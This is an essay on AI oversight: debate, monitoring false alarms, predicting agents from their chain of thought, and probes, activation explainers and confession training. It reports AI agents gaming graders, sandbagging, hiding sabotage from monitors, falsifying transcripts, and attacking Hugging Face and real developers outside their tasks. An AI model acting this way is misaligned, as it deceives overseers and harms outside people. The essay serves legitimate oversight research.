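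Applying this method to a modern reasoning model would mean grading its chain of thought, which OpenAI tries to avoid. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) instead train the solver only for correct answers, then train a separate translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a weaker model can check. This could avoid the loss of accuracy. A translation can help an overseer decide whether the answer is right, but it reveals little about how the solver reached the answer or why it chose that approach, and an overseer looking for bad intentions needs to know both.

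### Debate with a weaker judge

Debate relies on a second strong model to point out what the judge would miss. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested debate at Google DeepMind on hard mathematics problems. One copy of a Gemini model wrote a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker Gemini model judged whether the answer was right. If six of the judge's eight votes favoured the solver, for example, the solver earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but kept them out of the training.

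Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge by adding comments that impersonated it. Less than a third of the way through training, these comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak.

The peak itself rose only slightly. It was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when the researchers trained on the right answers. Debate therefore made up

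(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the difference. The more useful result is that accuracy didn't collapse, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The solver exploited this judge faster, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for much of the weakness. So a developer can sometimes compensate for a weak overseer by letting the models argue more.

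But when the critic faced the weakened judge, it invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question. In early experiments without a length limit, it won almost every debate by writing very long criticisms, so the researchers limited them to 150 words or fewer. They think this kind of training leads players to exploit the judge by default, unless developers restrict them. Debate also takes longer to train.

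The judge never saw either debater's chain of thought. Debate could therefore still work if models' reasoning became unreadable, as long as the models argued in ordinary language. It would help an overseer check a model's work, but would help much less with finding out what the model was thinking.

People may be better judges than AI models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for either side, didn't help.

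This was a real improvement, but 57.6% is not much better than chance. Starting accuracy was low partly because the researchers wanted about half of the judges to begin with a mistaken view of the topic. Combining several people's judgments by weighted voting did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. These models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate had less room to help. But if the pattern holds on harder questions, it would be a problem for oversight, because people have time for very little of the reading and AI models do the rest.

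### What happens as the gap grows?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on the decline. They had models of different abilities play four games, each between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it. They rated the players with Elo scores, the system that chess uses, in which

overseer's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((model's score − overseer's score) ÷ 400))

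An overseer 400 points behind in a game therefore wins one time in eleven. The researchers gave each model separate scores for overseeing and for evading oversight, and measured how both changed with its general ability. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseer were 400 points behind in general ability:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
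| Debate | Decide which side is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is far higher than the rest, but it is close to no oversight at all, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. These estimates assume the best available chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The chain fails if any link fails, so three links that each work 80% of the time would all work only 51% of the time.

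The same study gives some reason for hope. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better overseers but no better at defeating oversight. Backdoor Code showed the opposite pattern, but mainly because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked, and those working backdoors were no harder to spot.

These slopes determine whether an overseer can keep up while improving more slowly than the model it oversees. Suppose, for illustration, that every 100 points of general ability add 80 points to a model's skill as an overseer and 50 points to its skill at evading one. If the overseer never improves, it loses 50 points each time the other model gains 100. If both gain 100, the overseer gains 30 points on the other model. To keep up, it has to improve about 63% as fast as the other model (50 ÷ 80). In a game where evasion improves faster than oversight, an overseer that stays the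 same distance behind in general ability will still lose ground.

A fixed overseer therefore falls behind whenever models get better at evading it, but a slowly improving one may not. The games were simple, and the models, which are now old, were only pretending to be hostile. Engels and colleagues also didn't test how access to the other model's private reasoning would change the slopes. OpenAI found that weak monitors gain more from extra computing power when they can read the chain of thought, which suggests that this access could help.

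### When almost every alarm is false

Most of these tests contain plenty of misbehaviour. In real use it should be rare, which makes even a good monitor hard to use. Suppose a company runs an agent a million times and 100 of those runs are bad. Its monitor catches 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones:

true alarms: 100 × 0.90 = 90

false alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Only about one alarm in 112 is real. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them all would take one person about 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work, almost all of it spent on false alarms. The monitor still has a high g-mean² of 0.89 because OpenAI chose a measure that doesn't change with the number of bad runs.

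For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one innocent run in 11,000. That proportion is harder to reach when models behave better. If only 10 of the million runs were bad, the original monitor would raise 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

A second monitor could check the alarms before people do. If it were equally good and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would pass on 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones, which people could easily review. But two monitors reading the same strange passage may well misjudge it in the same way. If the second wrongly confirmed half of the false alarms, people would still have to review about 5,000 of them.

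A company could instead flag only the most blatant cases. According to thezvi, OpenAI's monitor caught 20 of 21 severe incidents involving GPT-5.5, but only 69% when OpenAI widened the count to 63 borderline cases. Catching more of the borderline cases would usually mean more false alarms.

False alarms may be manageable so far. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports, without giving figures, that they haven't been a big bottleneck for similar monitors on OpenAI's internal coding work. But the problem should grow as the gap in ability between monitor and model widens. Roytburg and colleagues' results on logic puzzles suggest that a weak monitor may raise more false alarms when it can't follow the reasoning. A person who can't follow the reasoning either will take longer to dismiss them.

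### Trend lines that would show oversight keeping pace

A useful chart would show the share of planted misbehaviour that monitors caught in each new generation of models, with the false alarm rate fixed in advance at, say, one per 10,000 innocent runs. The monitor should be the one the company would use at the time. If the share caught held steady or rose over several generations, while the tasks got harder and the models tried seriously to evade detection, oversight would be keeping pace.

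A second line should use the same old monitor throughout. If that line fell while the first held steady, the reasoning would be getting harder for a weak reader to follow, and better monitors would be compensating. Oversight would then depend on monitors continuing to improve. If both lines fell, oversight would already be getting weaker despite better monitors.

Running every test with and without the chain of thought would show how much readable reasoning helps the overseer. A narrowing gap between the two results would be good if monitors had become very good at judging actions, but bad if the chain of thought no longer helped, because the overseer would have lost its best evidence.

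The chart should also include the cost of monitoring as a share of the cost of running the model. A company could keep its detection rate steady by doubling that share with every generation, but it couldn't do so for long.

Guan and colleagues say that OpenAI has added results from its full set of tests to the documentation for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and will report them for future models as long as monitoring the chain of thought remains an important safeguard. They also released most of the datasets so that other companies could do the same. But OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking as the main monitor in 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol for Astra, so researchers would need to rerun the tests with one monitor to compare scores across models. Astra's decline could be the start of a trend or a single bad result, and the next few models' scores should help show which.

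## Can people still predict what an AI agent will do?

A company can use a monitor to see what its agent has done. Before giving the agent more authority, the company also needs to know what the agent will do in untested situations. A record of good behaviour is only a limited guide to this, because agents with different aims can have identical records.

### Two bookkeepers

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to check its clients' books against their bank statements, and software marks each job complete when the two totals match. The agent might aim to get the books right, or it might be a score-seeker, which aims to get the job marked complete. In 200 ordinary jobs, the easiest way to make the totals match is to find the missing receipt or mistyped figure, so either agent would do that and pass. Then a client sends a statement with a page missing. An agent that wants correct books reports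 the missing page, while a score-seeker invents an entry to cover the difference.

Bayes' rule shows why the 200 successes don't help the company work out which agent it has:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence from a score-seeker ÷ chance of the evidence from the other agent)

Both agents would have passed all 200 jobs, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Another 2,000 successes of the same kind wouldn't change them either.

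Two agents' written reasoning might differ even when their actions don't. Suppose the totals in a set of accounts are £40 apart, and both agents look for the receipt and find it. One writes that it can't enter an adjustment without knowing what the money was for. The other writes that an adjustment would close the gap, but that the checking software rejects unexplained ones. The second agent's reasoning is a fairly good sign that it will enter an unexplained adjustment when the software can't detect it.

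Real notes would usually be less clear. Suppose the score-seeker mentions the checking software in 10% of its chains of thought and the other agent in 1%. Each chain that mentions it multiplies the odds of a score-seeker by 10, and each chain that doesn't multiplies them by 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.91. If the company starts at even odds and finds two mentions in 20 chains, the odds become

10² × 0.91^18 ≈ 18 to 1

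or about 95%. Twenty readable chains have told the company more than 200 successful jobs.

This works only if the score-seeker's aim affects what it writes. If training has taught it to leave that aim out, or if it can decide without writing anything, the company can judge it only by its results. The company could still send the agent a statement with a page removed and check whether it reports the gap. But a test like this detects only aims that somebody has thought of. An agent that wanted to avoid awkward questions from managers might report every missing page and hide something else. The test also works only if the agent believes it is a real job.

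### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is an unusually well-documented case of agents pursuing aims that differed from their assigned task. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In each task of the test, called ExploitGym, an agent had instructions to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data known as a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible by accident. An agent that kept to its instructions could only stop and report that such a task was impossible, but OpenAI's agents rarely gave up.

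No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission. An unsolved task was therefore about

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The trouble was heavily concentrated where doing the task and getting a good score had come apart.

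Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research colleague spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

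The agents' reasoning suggests that most of them mainly wanted to understand the scorer, the software that would grade them, though their actions alone would suggest that they wanted to steal the answers. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, 89 expressed interest in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. When the investigators' AI tools picked one main motive for each agent, they chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. Many agents had already obtained their flag by cheating, and they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way.

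OpenAI's scorer did no such check. Someone who knew how the scorer worked and that the agents were trying to get a high score would have predicted that they would submit the flag and stop. To predict the attack, that person would also have needed to know about the agents' false belief. Predicting what an agent will do requires knowing both its aims and its beliefs, and readable reasoning can reveal both.

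Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the attack a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. That fits most of the evidence, but some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. The essay explains this by proposing several levels of goals, including a tendency to repeat whatever led to success in the past. OpenAI similarly believes that the agents collaborated because they had worked together in training. These explanations are plausible, but a theory with several levels of goals could also explain many things the agents didn't do, which makes it less useful for prediction.

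### How far the inquiry depended on the reasoning

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They could have learned a good deal from the messages alone, because the agents discussed the scorer there too. But the messages were short and cryptic, and the transcripts contained doubts and motives that the agents may not have shared on the board.

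The transcripts show that many agents knew the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. This affects predictions of what agents would do next time, because clearer instructions are less likely to stop an agent that knows it is going outside its task than one that has misunderstood it.

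Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000. They found that it often made mistakes and uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They also couldn't rule out that it had misled them, which was especially worrying because copies of the same model had joined the attack. The counts of motives come from this AI analysis, and the investigators didn't have time to check them carefully.

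The agents in the collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but their transcripts had gaps and recorded a little over 90% of it. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsified entries that investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but subtler ones would have been harder to notice.

The agents showed little sign of trying to alter their chains of thought, even though they expected the scorer to read their transcripts. One possible reason is that OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, so the agents may have learned to disregard who reads them. If so, the policy helped preserve the evidence the investigators relied on most.

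The investigators could explain the attack much better than they could predict another one. OpenAI had cut off access to the research model, so they couldn't test whether the motives they had identified predicted its behaviour in new situations. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### Could OpenAI have seen it coming?

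OpenAI was already monitoring the chains of thought in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the monitoring system it has since deployed "would have caught the initial relevant activity" and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is believable because the agents wrote so openly about what they were doing, but it doesn't show that the monitors OpenAI had in July would have done as well. The deployed system is newer, and OpenAI had used hindsight from the incident to improve the monitors in its investigation.

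An alert is also useful only if people act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on June 27 and that responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

Catching an attack in its early stages is different from predicting it. There is some evidence that OpenAI could have made a longer-range forecast from the reasoning its models wrote during training. When the company later reviewed this text, it found that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software package without seeing the original, but found a way to access it. The agent briefly questioned whether using the original was allowed, then wrote, "We just need solve. Fine." It copied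 the original into its submission and received a high reward.

Someone reading that in June might have predicted that the model would cheat on impossible tasks, but it would have been much harder to predict that hundreds of agents would attack another company together. One of the three investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack had surprised her.

### When Claude Mythos 5 said an attack would be harmful

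Another incident, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, poses more of a problem for people who hope to predict agents from what they write. AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a flag from a simulated network, with internet access on and some safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). AISI found no real-world harm.

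The institute's researchers then recreated the situation in simulation and questioned the model about it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, but the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

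A model's answers about harm help predict its behaviour only if its behaviour varies with those answers. Suppose a hypothetical model attacked in 40% of the situations it labelled harmful and 45% of those it labelled harmless. Even if its labels were accurate, they would barely help an overseer predict whether it would attack. A developer who got satisfactory answers to such questions before release would have learned mainly that the model can identify harm.

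The reasoning that Mythos 5 wrote during its attacks was also misleading because it often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes a chain of thought in which the model judged that the code-hosting site GitHub was probably "genuinely real", yet apparently still treated the developers there as part of the test. In a separate incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet, while making extensive efforts to upload a malicious package to a public software library.

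Overseers could still use a model's weak arguments to predict what it will do. If the argument that "these people are simulated" often comes before an attack, a monitor can treat it as a warning sign, whether or not the model believes it. But overseers have to see several attacks to learn this pattern. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

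### Reasoning about graders and tests

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were metagaming, which means reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor them, not just about the task. In its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI distinguishes this from oversight gaming, in which a model also acts on that reasoning so that the test result no longer means what it should. For example, a model is only metagaming if it wonders whether a grader prefers short answers but answers as it would have anyway. It is oversight gaming if it works out that the grader checks for a line in a log and writes that line without doing the work.

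Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, causes a related problem. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 0.1% of cases when it thinks it is in a test and 5% when it doesn't. If it recognises 90% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

If it wrongly suspects a test in 10% of real jobs, its rate in real use is

0.1 × 0.1% + 0.9 × 5% = 4.51%

The test result is therefore too low by a factor of more than seven. Running more tests of the same kind would make the result more precise but would not correct this error.

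Readable reasoning partly solves this problem. Testers can set aside the runs where the agent has suspicions and find the 5% rate among the rest, but only if it writes those suspicions down. OpenAI measures metagaming only when a model puts it into words, and Astra tends to write less than its predecessor and leave more out. A low count for Astra could therefore mean either that it rarely thinks about graders or that it rarely mentions them. Six days after publishing its documentation, OpenAI revised it to stress that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that Astra is reliable across settings.

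In its own tests, AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it couldn't rule out that they behaved well because they knew they were being tested. In the follow-up to the July incident, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. An improvement from training should carry over to real use, but one that depends on the models knowing they are being tested may not.

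A model may behave worse in a test than in real use. Mythos 5's stated belief that it was in a test may have made it more willing to attack. To adjust a test result, testers would need to know whether the model thinks it is in a test and what it thinks a test permits.

### Predicting behaviour without knowing the goal

People can often predict behaviour without understanding the motives behind it. An insurer can predict roughly how many of its customers will crash next year without knowing why some of them drive carelessly. Similarly, a company could count how often its AI agents misbehave and expect about the same rate in future.

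This works well for frequent, familiar tasks. Suppose a company checks 54,000 ordinary coding tasks, the number in OpenAI's simulation for Astra, and never sees a particular kind of failure. If the real failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^54,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about

3 ÷ 54,000 ≈ 1 in 18,000

so the company can be fairly confident that the rate is no higher than this, provided that it would have noticed a failure and that future tasks are similar. Nobody needs to know what the agent wants. But at a million tasks a day, a rate of 1 in 18,000 would still mean about 55 failures a day. This might be acceptable if the failure is a badly named file, but not if it is a deleted customer database. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million tasks, the company would need about three million clean ones.

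Rare, high-stakes events are hard to predict from small samples, and their rates can also change sharply from one setting to another. OpenAI built a new test after the incident and found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could be more than 100 times lower with ChatGPT's instructions and software. A forecast based on a model's behavior in ChatGPT could therefore have been badly wrong about the same model in the ExploitGym runs.

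Agents also influence one another. Once the attack on Hugging Face was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been active on the board for several hours joined in. If 1,200 agents each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking, a company would expect only one or two attackers. Insurers face a similar problem with floods, which damage many houses at once, but they usually have records of earlier floods. Companies have few records of events like OpenAI's incident, which OpenAI describes as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events".

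Statistical forecasts can still be more specific than an overall rate. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board and the attack when their tasks were harder and they did more reasoning. A company could therefore limit how long agents work on tasks that may be impossible, without reading their reasoning. Such a limit is a useful precaution against a similar incident, though OpenAI discovered this pattern only after the attack.

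### Testing whether the reasoning helps

Researchers could measure how much readable reasoning adds to such forecasts. They could cut each Hugging Face transcript at the point where the agent learned of the attack, then ask forecasters to estimate the chance that it would join. Some forecasters would see only the agent's actions, its task's difficulty and the amount of reasoning it had done. Others would also see the reasoning. A standard score for each forecast is

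error = (forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the agent joined and 0 if it didn't. If 90% joined, someone who said 90% every time would have an average error of 0.09. To beat that, forecasters would have to pick out some of the agents that stayed away, such as one that wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical" and that it wouldn't take part.

The more important comparison would test forecasters on a situation unlike any they had studied, since statistics already work fairly well in familiar ones. For example, researchers could show some forecasters an agent's reasoning on ordinary office tasks, then ask all of them what the agent would do if it found a colleague's password. The test would have to include models like Mythos 5, whose statements about harm poorly predict their conduct. If forecasters who read the reasoning did no better than those who didn't, losing access to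 it would matter much less for prediction than people fear, though readable reasoning could still help monitors catch misbehaviour as it happens.

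## Can actions, activations and self-reports replace readable reasoning?

If a model's reasoning becomes unreadable, its overseers can still watch what it does, examine its activations and ask it what it did. These methods are already worth using because each catches some misbehaviour that never appears in the chain of thought. But to replace readable reasoning, they would have to catch the misbehaviour that overseers now find only by reading the chain of thought, and there is much less evidence that any of them can.

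### Watching what a model does

An action-only monitor has access to the task, the agent's commands and their results, and the final answer, but none of the reasoning. It works the same way whether the model reasons in English, shorthand or vectors, which makes it the most obvious fallback.

As mentioned earlier, action-only monitors scored higher on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, while monitors that also saw the reasoning generally scored lower. OpenAI found especially large gains in the action-only score on five tests, but Astra had become more open on only two of them:

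| Test | Why the score was higher for Astra | Real improvement? |
|---|---|---|
| Health questions with a patient's opinion | Its answers more often mentioned the opinion | Yes |
| Encoded science questions | Its answers more often mentioned the planted cue | Yes |
| Covert side tasks | It hid leaked figures less skilfully | No |
| Asking for consent before acting | The monitor missed two of Sol's violations, too few to mean much | No |
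| Impossible coding tasks | The monitor raised false alarms about Sol's honest attempts | No |

A developer who looked only at the average would overestimate the improvement, and the gain from clumsy hiding could disappear with the next model.

Action monitoring worked well in a test where the action was plainly harmful. OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra wrote much less reasoning than usual, and none at all for some of its successful attacks. A monitor that could also see the actions caught every attack.

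Deliberate underperformance leaves no such trace. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Someone who saw only the second set of answers would see a model that gets about three questions in ten wrong, which is also what an honest but weaker model would produce. The overseer would need to know what the model could have scored, which is what the test was supposed to find out. (Reading the reasoning didn't help much here either, once Astra had instructions to evade detection.)

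Some harmful plans also consist of routine engineering steps. In one of OpenAI's sabotage tests, Astra redirected a request to an unmonitored copy of a model during genuine benchmark work and presented the change as a narrow, permitted test. A monitor let the change pass even though it had access to everything Astra wrote and did. An engineer might make the same change to track down a fault, so whether it is sabotage depends on the purpose.

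A company can require a person's approval for every change to monitoring, so that enforcing the rule doesn't depend on judging the change's purpose. That requirement would have stopped this plan, but each such rule interrupts honest work and covers only the steps that somebody thought to list.

### What a linear probe detects

The simplest of the small classifiers known as probes is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results:

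score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The x's are the activation, and training sets the weights w and the constant b using examples that people have labelled. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the idea. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 2 and −1, and b is −2. A request for help with a break-in produces the activation (0.2, 1.5, −0.4), so its score is

0.1 + 3.0 + 0.4 − 2 = 1.5

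A standard formula, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−score), converts this score to a probability of about 82%. A harmless request with the activation (0.9, 0.1, 0.3) scores −1.65, which converts to a probability of about 16%.

A probe takes almost no extra compute to run because it reads activations the model computes anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) put the compute at less than a ten-thousandth of what a language-model monitor uses. Google DeepMind now uses probes in its public Gemini products to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

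Long inputs were the main obstacle. A simple probe averages its scores over all the tokens, so a short attack barely changes the average in a long prompt. If 50 tokens score 4 and the other 899,950 score −2, the average is about −1.9997, almost the same as for harmless text. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a probe of this kind missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts. The design they selected, which looks for the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens, missed 3%. Taking the highest score can produce many false alarms, because harmless text in a long prompt has more chances to score highly by accident. Another probe that used the highest score wrongly flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts, compared with 1.2% for the selected design.

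Probes and language models also work well together. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much, though the margins of error were wide. But the selected probe alone missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories, twice Flash's rate.

These results are good evidence for probes in general, but they concern what users ask for. Kramár and colleagues tested only inputs, and their long prompts were mostly code with a harmful request inserted, which is different from the text an agent produces over hours of work. To train a probe for secret sabotage by the model itself, a developer would need labelled examples of it. The developer could tell a model to sabotage something secretly, but obeying that instruction may produce different activations from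 deciding to do it.

### Turning activations into text

A probe also works only for the question it was trained on. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a more flexible tool, a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them in English. An overseer could ask it whether an agent believed an invoice was fake. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and base its answer on that text. It might then report what any reader of the invoice would think, even if the agent thought something else.

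Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs), described earlier, don't need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measure how accurately an NLA can rebuild an activation from its own description of it:

variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

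Their NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 would be perfect.

The most useful results so far concern suspicions that a model doesn't write down. In 16% of cases on a test of destructive coding, Anthropic found signs that Claude suspected it was being tested, although Claude never said so. The figure was 26% on a well-known set of software problems and under 1% in real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Claude had written nothing about being tested. The signs became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic, as expected if the descriptions reflect real suspicion.

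However, on a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the NLA found less suspicion than Claude had written in its own reasoning. The researchers sampled only 50 random tokens from each response. If 1% of the tokens expressed suspicion, the sample would miss them all about 60% of the time (0.99^50). But sampling can't fully explain the result, because descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it either.

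Using an NLA on every token would take a lot of computation, since it writes hundreds of words or word pieces about each one. At 300 tokens per description, describing a single coding attempt of 110,000 tokens would take 33 million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This made it easier to detect a model inventing facts, which goes on for many tokens, but harder to find a secret word that was prominent at only one point. An overseer therefore has to guess how many tokens the evidence will span before choosing how many to average.

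The descriptions can also be wrong. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a description picks out the right activation. A false description can do that, just as the nickname "Tiny" can identify the tallest man in an office. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev that fits this objection. Descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

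Researchers have had some success reducing false claims in descriptions of activations. Bazzani and Mossing had an AI judge reward accurate statements near the end of training, but when they used the judge throughout, the descriptions became vague. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, limited the growth of false claims by training on the whole range of activations that could fit a description. Both groups can check claims about the text the model was processing, but nobody has a similar way to check claims about the model's reasoning.

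### Can these tools explain behaviour?

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden motive and ask an auditor to find it. Anthropic used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploited known errors in the systems that score AI answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. Without access to the training data, an AI auditor with an NLA identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools.

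Results on behaviour that nobody planted are worse. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in ordinary use and tested its causes by editing the prompt. In one case, the model Gemma misread a short program 26 times out of 30, but only once in 30 after they renamed two values in the program from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked an AI agent to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. Activation oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders, which split activations into simpler features, did not improve its predictions.

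Their explanation is that the tools' outputs often include both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connect them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's output included the connection in only 0.6% of cases. Bazzani and Mossing similarly found that none of their improvements made NLAs better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. A planted motive may be easier to find because the model represents it as a single idea, whereas the cause of an ordinary mistake is a relationship between several things.

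The most direct test of whether NLAs could replace a chain of thought is to use them on reasoning that the model never wrote down. Researchers tried this on mathematics problems that two open-weight models had answered immediately. Even for correct answers to the easiest problems, only 16% of the NLAs' descriptions looked at all like a chain of reasoning, and some of those may have been guesses based on the problem itself. Larger models may reason more clearly in their activations, and better NLAs may recover more of that reasoning, but people can't yet use NLAs to follow unwritten reasoning the way they can follow a written chain of thought.

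Concepts that people lack would be even harder to find, because a developer can't label examples for a probe without knowing what to look for. An NLA needs no labels, but it has to put everything into words that its training has kept close to ordinary English. Its reconstructions explain 60% to 80% of the variance in activations, and nobody knows how much of the rest is noise and how much is thought that English describes badly. In early experiments without examples of readable summaries to start from, some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs drifted into garbled text while their reconstructions improved, so English may be a poor fit for some of what activations contain. This is consistent with Taylor's judgement that such methods are not yet mature enough to compensate for losses elsewhere.

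### Training models to confess

Asking models about themselves works badly. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.04 between how models said they would behave and what they did. The models also understated their harmful behaviour. Their answers about AI assistants in general predicted their behaviour better (0.16), which suggests that a model may know little about itself in particular.

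OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes an attempt to train models to report honestly on what they have just done. The model first gives its normal answer, then writes a separate confession about whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and an admission never lowers the reward for the answer.

Suppose a model passes a coding test by deleting the part it can't solve, and earns 1 point. If admitting this cost it the point, training would teach it to keep quiet. With a separate reward, the totals might be

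cheats and admits it: 1 + 1 = 2

cheats and denies it: 1 + 0 = 1

In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the OpenAI researchers compare confession training to an "anonymous tip line" that rewards the model for turning itself in. The method is meant to make cheating visible. It does not discourage cheating, since the model keeps any reward it earned that way, for example by deleting a test. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that OpenAI used confession training 25% of the time, and that in those cases GPT-5 did the task but was trained only on its confession.

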